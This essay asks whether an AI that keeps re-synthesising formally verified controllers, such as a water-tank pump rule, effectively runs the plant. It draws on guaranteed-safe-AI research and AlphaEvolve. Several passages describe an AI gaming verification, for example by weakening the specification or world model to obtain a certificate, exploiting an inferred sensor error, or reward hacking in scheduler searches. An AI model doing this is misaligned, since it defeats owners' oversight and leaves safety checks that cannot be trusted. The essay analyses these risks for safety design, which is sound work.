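# Repeated AI re-synthesis of verified controllers, and whether it puts the AI back in the control loop

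## Verified controllers and why they have to be replaced

A controller is a program or rule that turns measurements of a physical system into commands for that system. Examples include a thermostat and the software behind a car's cruise control. Engineers call the physical system the plant, and the repeated cycle of measuring the plant, computing a command and applying it the control loop. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, a summary of the opening chapter of Åström and Murray's textbook on feedback, treats that cycle as central to the subject.

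AI systems can now write controllers and find mathematical proofs that the controllers are safe. This makes it possible to use a powerful AI on a machine without letting it run the machine. The AI writes the controller, a separate and much simpler program checks the proof, and the controller then works alone. But controllers go out of date, for example when pumps wear, rainfall changes or owners want a lower electricity bill, and each time the AI has to write a replacement. This is called re-synthesis. Writing a single controller gives the AI little influence over what the machine does a month later, but writing a new one every hour may give it a good deal of influence, even if every controller comes with a valid proof.

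### What the guarantee consists of

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gave the approach its most general form. The paper uses "guaranteed safe AI" for a family of methods that give a system a quantitative safety guarantee, built from three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings. A safety specification defines mathematically which effects are acceptable. A verifier provides the guarantee that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. The strongest guarantee is a formal proof; weaker ones put an upper bound on the probability of a violation. Under the paper's definition, the world model should also cover every future effect that bears on the specification and, where feasible, err on the side of including too much.

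For controllers, the guarantee usually comes as a certificate, meaning a proof or other mathematical object that a small trusted program can check. Finding a certificate may take an enormous search, but checking one takes little computation, and Dalrymple and colleagues put the size of a proof checker at a few hundred lines of human-written code. People have to trust the checker, the specification and the world model, but they don't have to trust the AI that wrote the controller or even understand its proof. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) built a research programme on this division of labour. In the programme's first thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) wanted black-box AI to do the hard searching while teams of humans audited the world models, because the whole certification depends on them.

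The AI must also not change the statement it is proving. In *LLM2Cert* (2026), a language model proposes certificates, and either an automatic logic solver or the proof assistant Lean checks them. *LLM2Cert* fixes the theorem first so that repeated failures and corrections cannot turn it into an easier one. This precaution is sensible because, as the paper notes, template choices and numerical approximations in existing tools can change the proposition that a tool certifies.

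Language models are already good at this search. In *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games*, Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2026) connected OpenAI's GPT-5, which newer models have since overtaken, to KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that mix software with physics. They gave it five problems, including a train's air brakes and the coolant system of a nuclear plant. The prover's own automation solves none of them. With GPT-5, the system verified all five and synthesised a control solution for four, within a budget of eight runs and 24 dollars per proof. A human expert had needed three days for the coolant proof. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that the agency was dropping a planned effort to develop specialised models because he expected general frontier models to gain many of the same skills by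 default. If writing and proving a controller costs a few dollars, frequent replacement becomes an ordinary engineering option.

Offline verification means checking a controller completely before it goes into operation. Because the controller is not yet running the plant, the check can take three days if necessary. The controller is a fixed file that engineers can read, test, store and later compare with the file that is actually running. Once the controller is running, no AI computes any commands. Its response to every possible measurement is already fixed, so a later change in the AI, whether from an update or an attack, cannot affect the plant.

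### A tank with a pump

A water tank shows all of this with arithmetic that anyone can follow. The tank's level must stay between 1 m and 9 m. Inflow raises it by anything from 0 to 0.5 m per hour, and a pump can lower it by up to 1 m per hour. Write $x$ for the level, $w$ for the inflow and $u$ for the pumping rate. The specification is $1 \le x \le 9$ at all times. The world model is

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = w - u, \qquad 0 \le w \le 0.5, \qquad 0 \le u \le 1,$$

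where the inflow may jump about inside its range however it likes. The controller reads the level every six minutes and follows this rule:

- At 8 m or more, run the pump at full power.
- At 2 m or less, stop the pump.
- In between, leave the pump as it is.

In six minutes the inflow can add at most 0.05 m and the pump can remove at most 0.1 m. Suppose the level at a reading is anywhere from 1 m to 9 m.

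If the reading is between 8 m and 9 m, the pump runs. It removes 1 m per hour while at most 0.5 m per hour comes in, so the level falls by 0.05 m to 0.1 m before the next reading and stays between 7.9 m and 9 m.

If the reading is between 1 m and 2 m, the pump is off and the level can only rise or stand still. It stays between 1 m and 2.05 m.

If the reading is between 2 m and 8 m, the pump may be on or off. The level can range from 1.9 m to 8.05 m.

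The level stays in the range through the next reading, so the same argument applies again from there, for as long as the world model holds. The range from 1 m to 9 m is therefore a safe set for this controller, meaning a set of states that the plant never leaves once inside.

Control theorists call such a set forward invariant. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) traces the standard test for it to Nagumo in the 1940s. To apply the test, we describe the set as the states where some smooth function $h$ is zero or more, then check only the boundary. The set is invariant exactly when $h$ is not decreasing anywhere on that boundary. For the tank, we can use $h(x) = (x-1)(9-x)$, whose rate of change is $(10-2x)(w-u)$. At 1 m, with the pump off, this is $8w$, which is never negative. At 9 m, with the pump on, it is $8(1-w)$, which is at least 4. The boundary test is the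 quickest way to see why the rule works, but the theory assumes that the controlled system has no sudden jumps. A pump that switches on and off does jump, so the case-by-case argument is the one to rely on here.

A safe set is a property of a controller and a world model together, not of the tank. *On the Degree of Safety* (2026) distinguishes whether some controller can keep the plant in a set from whether a particular controller does. For example, a controller that ran the pump nonstop in dry weather would lower the level from 9 m to 1 m in eight hours and then take it out of the range. Two safe controllers can also have different safe sets, so handing over a running plant from one to the next is a separate problem.

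The example is only slightly simpler than what people verify in practice. *Hybrid Systems Verification with Isabelle/HOL* (2021) contains a machine-checked proof for a similar tank, whose switching points are also one unit inside the limits. The pump fills that tank instead of emptying it, and the flow rates are constant instead of varying within a range. By 2026, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the second version of ARIA's programme thesis, listed water and wastewater operations among the possible applications.

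The tank's guarantee combines a strong proof with a limited specification. Dalrymple and colleagues grade verifiers from level 0 to level 10 and specifications from level 0 to level 7. The tank's proof is at level 10, short enough for a person to read and check. Its specification is at level 3, a hand-written statement of one limited property. It covers the tank's water level but not, for instance, where the pumped water goes.

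### What forces a new controller

Equipment changes over time, but not every change calls for a new controller. If the pump wears until it can lower the level by only 0.7 m per hour, it still outpaces the heaviest inflow, the proof still holds, and the old controller can stay. If it wears to 0.4 m per hour, the level climbs by 0.1 m per hour in the heaviest inflow even with the pump at full power, and no controller can hold the 9 m limit. The controller does have to be replaced if the owner installs a better pump that can lower the level by 12 m per hour. A tank at just over 2 m can then lose up to 1.2 m between two readings and end up near 0.8 m, so the switching point at 2 m has to move up.

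The world model may also be wrong, or become wrong. If a storm brings 1.2 m per hour, the level rises by 0.2 m per hour even with the pump at full power. A tank that stood at 8 m is then over the limit after five hours, although the controller has done exactly what its designers verified. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for this risk: if the world model has at most a probability $\epsilon$ of being wrong at each step, a guarantee proved over $n$ steps holds in the real world with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. If $\epsilon$ is one in a thousand per day, this lower bound falls to about 69 percent after a year. For self-driving cars, they want monitors that check the model's assumptions during operation. The tank could have one too, since a rise of more than 0.05 m between readings with the pump off means that the inflow has left the range the model assumes.

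The storm also shows why a controller that uses forecasts would be useful. A tank at 2 m when the storm begins takes 35 hours to overflow. If the storm lasts a day, a tank that starts below 4.2 m won't overflow, and an AI that had read the weather report the evening before could have written a controller that pumped the tank down in time.

Requirements also change. If the fire service asks for a reserve of 3 m, the old controller no longer meets the requirements, because it lets the level fall to 1.9 m.

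The last reason to replace a controller is to improve performance, even when nothing has gone wrong. If electricity is cheaper at night, for example, a controller that does most of its pumping then would save money. This cause probably shortens the time between replacements the most. Pumps wear out over years, but prices and forecasts change through the day, so there is always a slightly better controller for the next few hours.

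Arya, Mora and colleagues (2026), in *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems*, built a system that makes these decisions by itself. Most of their tests use a simulated agent that has to visit goals on a grid while avoiding a moving obstacle, with a new map for each run. Before a run, a manager program takes the current controller, a short list of rules written by a language model, and uses the model checker PRISM to compute its worst-case probabilities on the new map. The manager keeps the controller if it passes. Otherwise it tries the others in its library, and the language model writes a new one only if they all fail. In their worked example, a controller has to reach the goals in the right order with a probability of at least 0.8. The current controller's probability on the new map is 0.793, so the manager triggers a re-synthesis, which returns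 a controller with 0.822. On grid maps the language model had not been shown, however, its rule lists passed about 90 percent of the time, and checking a stored list was 15 to 103 times faster than synthesizing a strategy for the map from scratch. How often an AI has to write a new controller thus depends partly on how general its earlier ones were.

### Three kinds of change

A replacement can alter very different things. The smallest change is to a parameter, such as moving the upper switching point from 8 m to 8.5 m. Let $L$ and $H$ be the lower and upper switching points, $T$ the time between readings in hours, $p$ the pump's rate and $w_{\max}$ the heaviest inflow. The argument for the tank works for any values, with $L$ below $H$, that satisfy

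$$p \ge w_{\max}, \qquad H + w_{\max}T \le 9, \qquad L - pT \ge 1.$$

If a new parameter satisfies three inequalities, the old proof still applies. *On verification and constraint generation for families of similar hybrid automata* (2025) automates this step for a very similar tank, leaving the flow rates and the overflow level as symbols and deriving the conditions that keep the level safe. Kabra and colleagues' train controllers work the same way, with the train's weight left unspecified.

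The AI may also change the controller's structure. If it replaces the three-line rule with a planner that schedules the pump a day ahead, the three cases of the old proof no longer correspond to anything in the program. The new controller needs a new proof of the same statement, that the level stays between 1 m and 9 m.

Changing the specification or the world model changes that statement, and the checker cannot tell whether the change is justified, because it only confirms that a proof fits the statement it comes with. *From Natural Language to Certified H-infinity Controllers* (2025) describes five cooperating AI agents that turn plain-language requirements into certified controllers designed to limit the effect of disturbances. One of the five analyses failures and revises the specification when the requirements cannot be met. This may be reasonable during design, where an engineer sees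 the revision. An agent with the same power over the tank whose worn pump manages only 0.4 m per hour would have two easy ways to get a valid certificate. It could drop the 9 m limit from the specification or lower the heaviest assumed inflow to 0.4 m per hour, but neither change would help keep the actual water level below 9 m.

In *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, Eslami and Yu (2026) similarly list what an AI might change in a running system: the controller's parameters, the choice of controller, the connections between its components, and the goal. They leave out the world model, which in a verified design should be listed with the goal because weakening either one makes the theorem easier to prove.

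### From once to every six minutes

The re-synthesis interval is the time between one replacement of the controller and the next. Verification time is how long it takes to get from a finished candidate to an accepted certificate, including the search for the proof. Review time is how long people need to read the candidate and approve or reject it. If writing, verification and review happen one after another, the interval has to be at least as long as all three together. An operator who has several versions in progress at once can install a new controller every hour even though each takes three hours to check. But each controller is then based on information that is three hours old when it starts work, and in that time the level in the tank may have risen by 1.5 m or fallen by 3 m.

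The table sets out one plausible arrangement for the tank at five intervals.

| Interval | Controllers | What the AI reads | What the AI changes | Who approves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Once | 1 in total | Tank drawings, pump data, old inflow records | Writes the controller and its certificate | Engineers, before the tank goes into service |
| Yearly | 1 a year | A year of level readings, maintenance reports | Parameters, sometimes structure; proposes updates to the world model | The same engineers, at the annual service |
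| Daily | 365 a year | Current level, weather forecast, electricity prices | Switching points, pumping schedule, expected inflow for the day | An operator, from a summary |
| Hourly | 8,760 a year | The last ten readings, the newest forecast | Switching points and schedule | The checker; an operator sees a log |
| Every control step | 87,600 a year | Each reading as it arrives | The rule that produces the next command | The checker alone |

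The right-hand column is not inevitable, since a cautious owner could require an engineer's signature on all 8,760 hourly controllers if there were enough engineers to review each one properly. The system of Arya and colleagues is triggered by events instead of a clock and combines features of several rows. The language model receives the map, the requirements and a report on where its last attempt failed. It can rewrite the rules completely but cannot change the requirements. No person approves the result. The manager deploys a controller that PRISM has verified and, by default, postpones the run if no controller has been verified.

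In the bottom row, choosing the controller amounts to choosing a single command, which a checker can refuse. Suppose the level is 5.3 m. The AI may write a rule with a careful response to every level from 1 m to 9 m, but the rule will be gone in six minutes, and only its response to 5.3 m ever reaches the pump. In the top row, by contrast, the AI wrote its rule before any of the readings existed.

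Eslami and Yu distinguish autonomy from agency, which seems a useful way to sort the rows. A system is autonomous if it generates commands without outside help under a fixed control law, and it has agency if it can modify that law during operation. Read literally, this would count even a yearly revision as agency, because the tank stays in operation and water keeps flowing in while the AI works on the next version. Few engineers would describe a yearly revision as an AI running the tank, so it remains unclear where on this scale, if anywhere, the AI is back in the control loop.

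## The view that each verified controller remains an artifact

On one view the AI never gets back into the control loop, even if it writes a new controller every six minutes. Its holders regard a verified controller as an artifact, a finished product like a valve or a printed timetable. A supplier who delivers a new valve every week still doesn't operate the pipe. The argument has four steps:

1. No controller runs on the plant until a checker has accepted its certificate.
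2. The checker is small and independent of the AI.
3. Once a controller is running, it computes every command without the AI.
4. A certificate covers everything its controller can do from any state in the safe set, so it is worth as much for the 8,760th controller of the year as for the first. How often the AI writes a controller therefore makes no difference to the guarantee.

If the AI writes a controller that could let the tank's level rise to 9.5 m, by mistake or on purpose, no valid certificate exists and the previous controller keeps running. The AI still chooses which of many safe controllers runs next. Critics call this runtime decision authority, meaning the power to change a controller's parameters, structure or goals while the plant is operating. A defender can answer that the owners accepted all of those controllers when they wrote the specification. If the owners care whether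 the level usually sits at 3 m or at 8 m, they can add a requirement for it.

### Planning kept apart from acting

In 2022, Dalrymple (davidad) proposed separating three activities in his online post *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. People and AI services build the world model and record what the people affected want. A planner then searches for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that does well in that model. Only the finished policy acts in real time. His example of this separation was MuZero, a game-playing program that he thought could probably still beat GPT-4 at Go. People were to review the world model and decide on each policy before deployment, but he kept them out of "the innermost loops of real-time action". The proposal was meant for an AI powerful enough to end the period in which AI could destroy humanity, a far larger task than controlling a water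 tank. He later marked the post as largely outdated by his ARIA thesis, though he still counts that programme as an open agency architecture.

The post also explains how AI can speed up the checking itself, which can take an enormous amount of computation for a large system. davidad wanted AI to affect only how much computation the checking takes, never whether its result is correct. One of the algorithms he names is branch-and-bound. Suppose the checker has to confirm that the tank's level cannot be above 9 m at the next reading. Over the whole range from 1 m to 9 m the pump may be off, so the upper bound is 9.05 m and the proof fails. The checker then splits the range and tries each part. If the AI suggests a split at 8 m, the lower part gives at most 8.05 m and the upper part, where the pump is running, at most 8.95 m, which completes the proof. If the AI suggests 5 m, the upper part gives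 9.05 m again and the checker has to split once more. A malicious AI could prolong the checking indefinitely with bad splits, but it could not make the checker accept an unsafe controller, because the parts must still cover the whole range and the checker computes every bound itself.

Every policy in the design also has a time limit. According to the 2022 post, the top-level policy's limit might be some decades. *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, a 2023 explanation by Kolly and Segerie that Davidad proofread, gives as examples a week for the top-level policy and a minute for the narrow policies that carry out its tasks. A narrow policy's reward turns negative after the limit unless it has shut down gracefully. If the top-level policy malfunctions, people delete it and repeat the modelling, planning and checking.

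The plan thus included re-synthesis from the start, even of controllers that last a minute, since the top-level policy writes the specifications for training the narrow controllers. But the top-level policy has passed the model checker, while the AI that writes the tank's hourly controllers has not. This difference seems more important than how long each controller lasts.

Kolly and Segerie trace the name of the plan to Eric Drexler, whose *The Open Agency Model* describes a similar division of labour that doesn't rely on proofs. Generative models propose several plans, other systems criticise and compare them, and task-specific agents carry out the chosen steps within schedules and budgets. Drexler divides the work by role rather than ability, so very capable models could fill any or all of the roles. Frequent revision is welcome in this model, because people keep control by taking small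 steps, monitoring the results and changing the plan. But a critic's approval is a judgement, and a critic that is wrong about one plan in a thousand will probably let several bad ones through in a year of hourly plans. A sound proof checker has no such error rate, which is why the fourth step of the argument needs proofs.

In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued that building AI to provably satisfy human requirements is the only way to guarantee safe, controlled artificial general intelligence.

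### From gatekeepers to tools

ARIA's programme named the first step of the argument the gatekeeper. In the programme's first thesis, Dalrymple added a backup controller that performs less well but has stronger guarantees, and the system switches to it if verification of the main controller fails. The thesis also had a political aim. Dalrymple thought the leading players could rationally agree to use frontier AI only inside such systems if they believed that the research would take less than 15 years and would yield more than 5 percent of unconstrained AI's potential value along the way.

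Ammann, who has since succeeded him as programme director, rewrote the thesis in May 2026. She considers a timely international consensus on gatekeepers less likely than before, and the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient. ARIA had set aside £18 million for fine-tuning models but put it into tools instead, including modelling languages, databases and review interfaces. These should let fleets of AI agents produce verified artifacts much faster than people can. The programme is putting cybersecurity first and plans to move on to physical plants as the tools mature. One option for plants is a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller, with a certificate for their combined behaviour.

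Without an international agreement, the first step of the argument depends on each owner. A tank owner in a hurry can install an uncertified controller, and good proof tools won't prevent it.

The tools also make frequent re-synthesis more practical. Ammann wants agents to propose and check changes at their own pace, using a database that can require a proof with each change and avoids re-checking everything else. As this way of working grows, she expects trust to rest increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them. She concedes that how much AI can help the programme still depends on how aligned and reliable the AI is. Her agents will also help people write world models and specifications, which the checker takes as given. An unreliable AI could therefore do more than cause delays, which is all the four steps alone would suggest.

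### A scheduling rule in Google's data centres

By the spring of 2024, Google had put an AI-written scheduling rule into its data centres, where a program called Borg assigns computing jobs to machines. A machine can run out of memory while it still has free processors, which are then stranded. To avoid this, the rule scores every machine that could take a job, and Borg picks the one with the highest score, subject to some other objectives.

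Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe how Google DeepMind's coding agent of that name improved the rule. Language models proposed changes to the existing code, a simulator scored each version on historical records of workloads and capacity, and good versions became the starting points for further changes. The result is short enough to print here. Let $c$ be the share of a machine's free processor capacity that the job needs, and $m$ the share of its free memory. The score is

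$$-\left(c + m + \frac{m}{c} + \frac{c}{m}\right).$$

The two fractions add up to 2 if $c$ and $m$ are equal and to more if they are not, so the rule favors machines on which the job takes similar shares of the free processors and memory. Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 8 GB. On a machine with 8 processors and 32 GB free, both shares are 0.25 and the score is −2.5. On a machine with 4 processors and 64 GB free, the shares are 0.5 and 0.125 and the score is −4.875. The job goes to the first machine. On the second, it would have left 2 processors and 56 GB free, and much of that memory might have gone unused for lack of processors.

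Google tested the rule on recent workloads that the search had not seen, then rolled it out to the entire fleet. Measurements after the rollout showed that it recovers an average of 0.7 percent of the fleet's computing resources. Novikov and colleagues preferred code to a neural network trained by trial and error, through deep reinforcement learning, because the code performed better and was easier for engineers to interpret, debug, predict and deploy.

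Novikov and colleagues report tests of the rule but no formal proof. They call the scheduling decisions "effectively correct by construction" because the rule only ranks machines that Borg has already found able to run the job. A bad rule could waste capacity, but it could not send a job to a machine without room for it. Borg's filter thus provides some of the assurance that a certificate provides for the tank. A proof about the rule itself would have to cover cases such as a job that requests no processor capacity, where the formula divides by zero. Borg may never pass such a job to the rule, but the proof would have to assume this, and someone would have to check the assumption.

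An artifact does not have to be readable. *Solving virtual machine puzzles* (Worah and Maas, 2025) describes scheduling that repeatedly updates its predictions of how long each virtual machine will last. Google compiled the learned prediction model into Borg and released it like any other code change. A neural network that stays fixed between releases satisfies the third step of the argument as well as a line of code does.

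Google DeepMind (2025) reported in May that AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule had been in production for over a year. It is unclear whether later versions followed. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), which reviews the system's next year, lists new rules for managing caches and for Google's Spanner database but no successor to the scheduling rule. *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026), which announces the commercial release, does not mention one either. In it, one customer, the software company JetBrains, says its engineers are still responsible for the benchmark, the review and the decision to release.

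On the public record, the scheduling rule belongs in the top row of the tank's table, because an AI wrote it once and it ran well without the AI. It is good evidence that such artifacts work, but it does not bear on hourly replacement. Some researchers are now trying continual replacement. *Autopoiesis* (2026), for example, presents a self-evolving system for serving language models as conditions change.

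### Search pressure on the theorem

A commenter who summarised davidad's plan under the 2022 post thought it an obvious difficulty that anything able to find the required policy "is putting adversarial pressure on your theorem". A strong search tries a great many candidates and keeps those that pass the checker and score well. If some controller satisfies the formal statement but still does harm in reality, a strong search is much more likely to find it than an engineer who writes one sensible controller and stops. The commenter thought such a theorem might be useful even if it could not withstand a superintelligent adversary.

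This can happen without malice. The tank's original controller starts the pump at 8 m, so in normal operation the water rises no higher than 8.05 m. The level sensor could read 0.95 m too low and the tank would still stay within its 9 m limit. The world model doesn't include sensor errors, but the slack covers them. Now suppose the AI has to put off pumping until electricity is cheap. Every centimetre of storage helps, so the best switching point is the highest one the proof permits, which is 8.95 m. The new certificate is valid, but if the sensor reads 10 cm too low, the pump starts only after the water has passed the limit.

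AI-designed schedulers have had the same problem. *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure* (2026), a survey, names AlphaEvolve's as the only production deployment in a group of such studies, and reports that evolved policies can overfit the program that evaluates them. Several studies also report reward hacking, in which a search exploits flaws in the scoring. Those searches were scored by simulators and tests. In ARIA's 2025 interview, Dalrymple said that a trusted proof checker is much harder to hack, because the AI has to prove correctness for all cases and not just the test cases. He is right, but "all cases" means all cases in the world model, which the proof for the 8.95 m switching point does cover.

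Davidad did not reply directly to the remark about adversarial pressure in the discussion under his post, but several of his other answers bear on it. He argued that model checking could rule out harmful behaviour entirely, relative to the specification, whatever caused the AI to produce it. The proof would hold for the actual neural network, including the parts that nobody understands. He also thought that helping a checker compute tighter bounds gives an AI very little opportunity to coordinate with other AIs or seek power.

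These answers deal with a bad controller. The plan guards against a bad world model by proving each policy against a large set of models at once, so that a policy fails if the harm shows up in even one of them. For the tank, the proof could be required to hold for every sensor error up to 0.2 m, which would lower the highest permissible switching point to 8.75 m. This works only if someone thinks to include sensor errors. Davidad expected few holes that an AI could exploit by working out that the real dynamics differ from the best theory, but he called this an intuition. It also concerned physics, whereas a badly calibrated sensor is an ordinary engineering oversight.

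Re-synthesis also removes another protection in the 2022 design. There, the formal world model is the planner's only source of information, so the planner cannot learn that the real plant differs from the model. An AI that rewrites the tank's controller every hour reads fresh measurements each time. If it is a general frontier model, it also has a lot of information about tanks and sensors that is not in the equations. After a month it may have inferred that the sensor reads low, and it could then choose controllers that exploit the error and still have valid certificates.

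To catch errors in the specification, davidad relied mainly on human review. He hoped that formal statements could be compact and that people could review them as programmers review code, and he pointed out that at least three people had reviewed each of the several billion lines in Google's codebase. He also wanted the specification to cover less. Kolly and Segerie report his comparison with hearing: a limit of 80 decibels protects people's ears even if whoever set it knows nothing about music. He was optimistic about finding requirements that would keep an AI safe for a few weeks, but Kolly and Segerie warned that relying on such a partial solution for decades could be risky. Replacing the controller every week does not avoid this problem, because the same specification may stay in force for years.

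How much risk repetition adds depends on what changes between searches. If each search independently had a one in 10,000 chance of producing a certified controller that exploits a gap, the chance of at least one such controller in a year would be 0.01 percent with yearly replacement and 58 percent with hourly replacement (8,760 searches). But searches against the same specification and world model are not independent, because they share any gap. Repetition cannot create a gap, though it makes finding an existing one more likely, so the total risk cannot exceed the chance that there was a gap to begin with.

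In the tank's hourly arrangement, the AI changes only the switching points and the schedule, so people can examine the statement once and improve it whenever they find a fault. In the daily arrangement, the AI also sets the expected inflow, which is part of the world model. The owner then relies on 365 new assumptions a year, none of which the checker tests. In this respect the daily arrangement may well be riskier, even though the AI writes one controller a day instead of 24.

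## The view that a re-synthesizing AI is an agent in the loop

Critics of the artifact argument, which considers one controller at a time, look at the whole series. With hourly replacement, the AI reads how the tank behaved under the previous pumping rule and then changes the rule, 8,760 times a year. These critics see the AI and its successive controllers as one agent that operates the tank, and each certified file as merely the form in which that agent's decision reaches the pump.

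### Five levels of runtime authority

Eslami and Yu provide terms for this claim. They define agency as runtime decision authority over elements ranging from a controller's parameters to its goal. Each element may be fixed in advance, or it may be selected from a list or generated while the plant runs. They distinguish five levels of agency, and each level includes the powers of those below it.

| Level | What the AI decides while the plant runs | Example for the tank |
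|---|---|---|
| 1. Fixed policy | Nothing | The original rule runs unchanged: pump on at 8 m, off at 2 m |
| 2. Adaptation and memory | The parameters of one controller | The AI remembers last week's inflow and moves the upper switching point between 7 m and 8.5 m |
| 3. Switching strategies | Which prepared controller runs, and which tools to consult | The AI reads the forecast and picks either the engineers' storm controller or their cheap-electricity controller |
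| 4. Rearranging the workflow | How sensing, forecasting, planning and control connect | Before a storm, the AI inserts a rainfall predictor and a planner between the level sensor and the pump |
| 5. New goals and designs | The objective and the design itself | The AI decides that the tank should hold a reserve for the fire service and writes a new controller to keep it |

This ranking does not depend on how intelligent the AI is. A frontier model that only moves the switching points is still at level 2. An AI that writes a whole new program every hour against a fixed specification is harder to place, because it generates the design, as at level 5, but the owners still set the goal. For such cases, the list of elements is more informative than the level number.

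Certificates do not lower the AI's level, because the AI still chooses among the controllers that the checker accepts. Eslami and Yu require every design generated at level 5 to belong to an admissible set, which keeps it compatible with stability and safety. For the tank, that set could be all controllers with a valid certificate.

Their distinction between autonomy and agency also weakens the third step of the artifact argument, that a running controller computes every command without the AI. That step can be true without showing that the AI is outside the loop. The tank's controller follows a fixed rule, so it can be fully autonomous and have no agency, while the AI that changes the rule has agency even though it never sends the pump a command.

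But Eslami and Yu do not settle the case of re-synthesis. They analyze only decisions made during operation and treat everything chosen before deployment as fixed, including the families of permitted controllers and the rules of governance. This line is clear when there is only one controller. When an AI replaces controllers on a running plant, "deployment" could mean the day the tank went into service or the moment the newest controller took over. On the first reading, every later replacement is a runtime decision, even a yearly one. On the second, the AI has no runtime authority, even if it writes a new controller every six minutes, because it finishes each one before that controller is deployed.

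### A causal test

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. This test does not depend on the word "deployment". A rock that happens to fit a pipe may block it perfectly, but it would not adapt if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets a price to maximise profit would probably set a different one if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive.

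Their worked example is a mouse on a row of three squares. It starts in the middle and chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it goes where it chose with a probability of 0.75 and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 0.9 and on the left otherwise. Choosing right wins the cheese with probability

$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.7,$$

and choosing left with probability 0.3. If an experimenter moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, or makes the ice so slippery that the mouse usually slips, the better choice becomes left. A mouse that has had time to learn about the change will switch, and this marks it as an agent.

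The test includes a second experiment to exclude things that change for other reasons. The experimenter cuts the link between the choice and its effects. If the mouse's choice no longer influenced where it ended up, moving the cheese should not alter its choice. A sign beside the tank that displays the current water limit fails this experiment, because it would still change with the limit even if nobody read it.

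Suppose the tank's owner fits the stronger pump, rated at 12 m per hour, and tells no one. A safe controller now has to stop the pump at 2.2 m instead of 2 m.

A frozen controller keeps using 2 m and eventually takes the water below the 1 m limit. It fails the test for the same reason as the thermostat Kenton and colleagues discuss, which would not adapt if someone turned its heater into a cooler.

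If the AI rewrites the controller every year, then at the next service it finds the steep drops in the records and raises the switching point. The tank may have gone below its limit many times by then, but the AI and its controllers together pass the test.

If the AI rewrites the controller hourly, it can detect the problem from the last ten readings, because the old pump could never lower the level by more than 0.1 m between two readings. The next controller uses 2.2 m. The AI can make this change without editing the world model, since 2.2 m also satisfies the inequalities for the old pump.

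The test does not separate the yearly arrangement from the hourly one, since both pass. Even a controller that the AI writes only once passes if we count the writing as part of the system, because the AI would have chosen 2.2 m had it known about the stronger pump. Kenton and colleagues accept this consequence. On their account, a thermostat is an agent only when taken together with the process that designed it. They consider this an insight, because simple systems often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

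*Discovering Agents* draws a distinction, taken from earlier work on causal games, that does separate the arrangements. An agent can adapt to changes that occur before it settles on its policy, but not to changes that occur afterwards. A controller written once therefore can't be adapted to anything that happens to the tank after installation. With re-synthesis, a change that comes too late for the current controller can be taken into account in the next one. The interval between syntheses is therefore the agent's reaction time, which is at most a year in one arrangement and about an hour in the other.

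### Where the boundary runs

These verdicts all depended on what we counted as the system. If we count only the controller, there is no agent. If we count only the AI, there is an agent, but it only writes files. If we count both, the agent's actions include pumping water. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their test is relative to a choice of variables, and that whether it finds an agent at all may depend on how coarse or fine those variables are.

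A badly chosen boundary can also hide what a system does. In a common learning design called actor-critic, the critic predicts how much reward each action would bring, and the actor takes the action with the highest prediction. Together the two parts pursue reward, and a coarse model that treats them as one agent captures this. Kenton and colleagues consider a finer model in which only the critic counts as an agent. Because the critic's only objective is accurate prediction, a standard analysis of incentives then wrongly concludes that the system is not trying to influence its surroundings or its reward. The parallel with the tank is loose, since the tank's controller learns nothing, but an analyst who examines the AI's files and the pump's commands separately could similarly miss that together they control the water.

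Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) go further in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, arguing that each of four conditions for agency depends on a choice by the observer. The conditions, taken from earlier philosophical work, are having a boundary, being the source of one's own actions, having a goal, and adapting in pursuit of it. For example, the tank's three-line rule switches the pump on and off as the water level changes, so it is adaptive if any change of output counts, but not if the rule itself must change. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal proof to later work. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that agency would then be a property of the observer's perspective, not an objective feature of the system.

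This objection seems less damaging in practice than in theory, because the owner's question usually determines the boundary. Whether the tank will overflow in the next half hour depends on the controller now running, the pump and the weather, so the AI can be left out. But no single controller explains why the level has averaged 8 m this year instead of 3 m, since each ran for only an hour. The explanation has to include how the AI chose them. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) favours a wide boundary for similar reasons. It adapts the definition of Kenton and colleagues to whole systems and requires, among other things, that the system can represent how its actions lead to outcomes.

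Drawing the boundary around both does not weaken any proof.

### Tools and agents

This question overlaps with an older dispute. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, a research group on AI risk, for neglecting the difference between tools and agents. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reposts the passage. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one for the user to take or ignore. Tools and agents both calculate which action would score highest on the data they have, but a tool summarises the calculation for a person, whereas an agent carries out the action. Karnofsky thought that even a very general AI could work as a tool and would be far safer that way.

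By this definition, the AI that proposes a new controller at the annual service is a tool, because engineers read the proposal and can reject it. In the hourly arrangement, the controller takes over once the checker accepts the proof, without anyone reading a summary. The AI's second step is therefore execution, though the checker limits what it can execute. Karnofsky's tool also treats its data as fixed, whereas the hourly AI keeps receiving new data that its earlier controllers helped produce.

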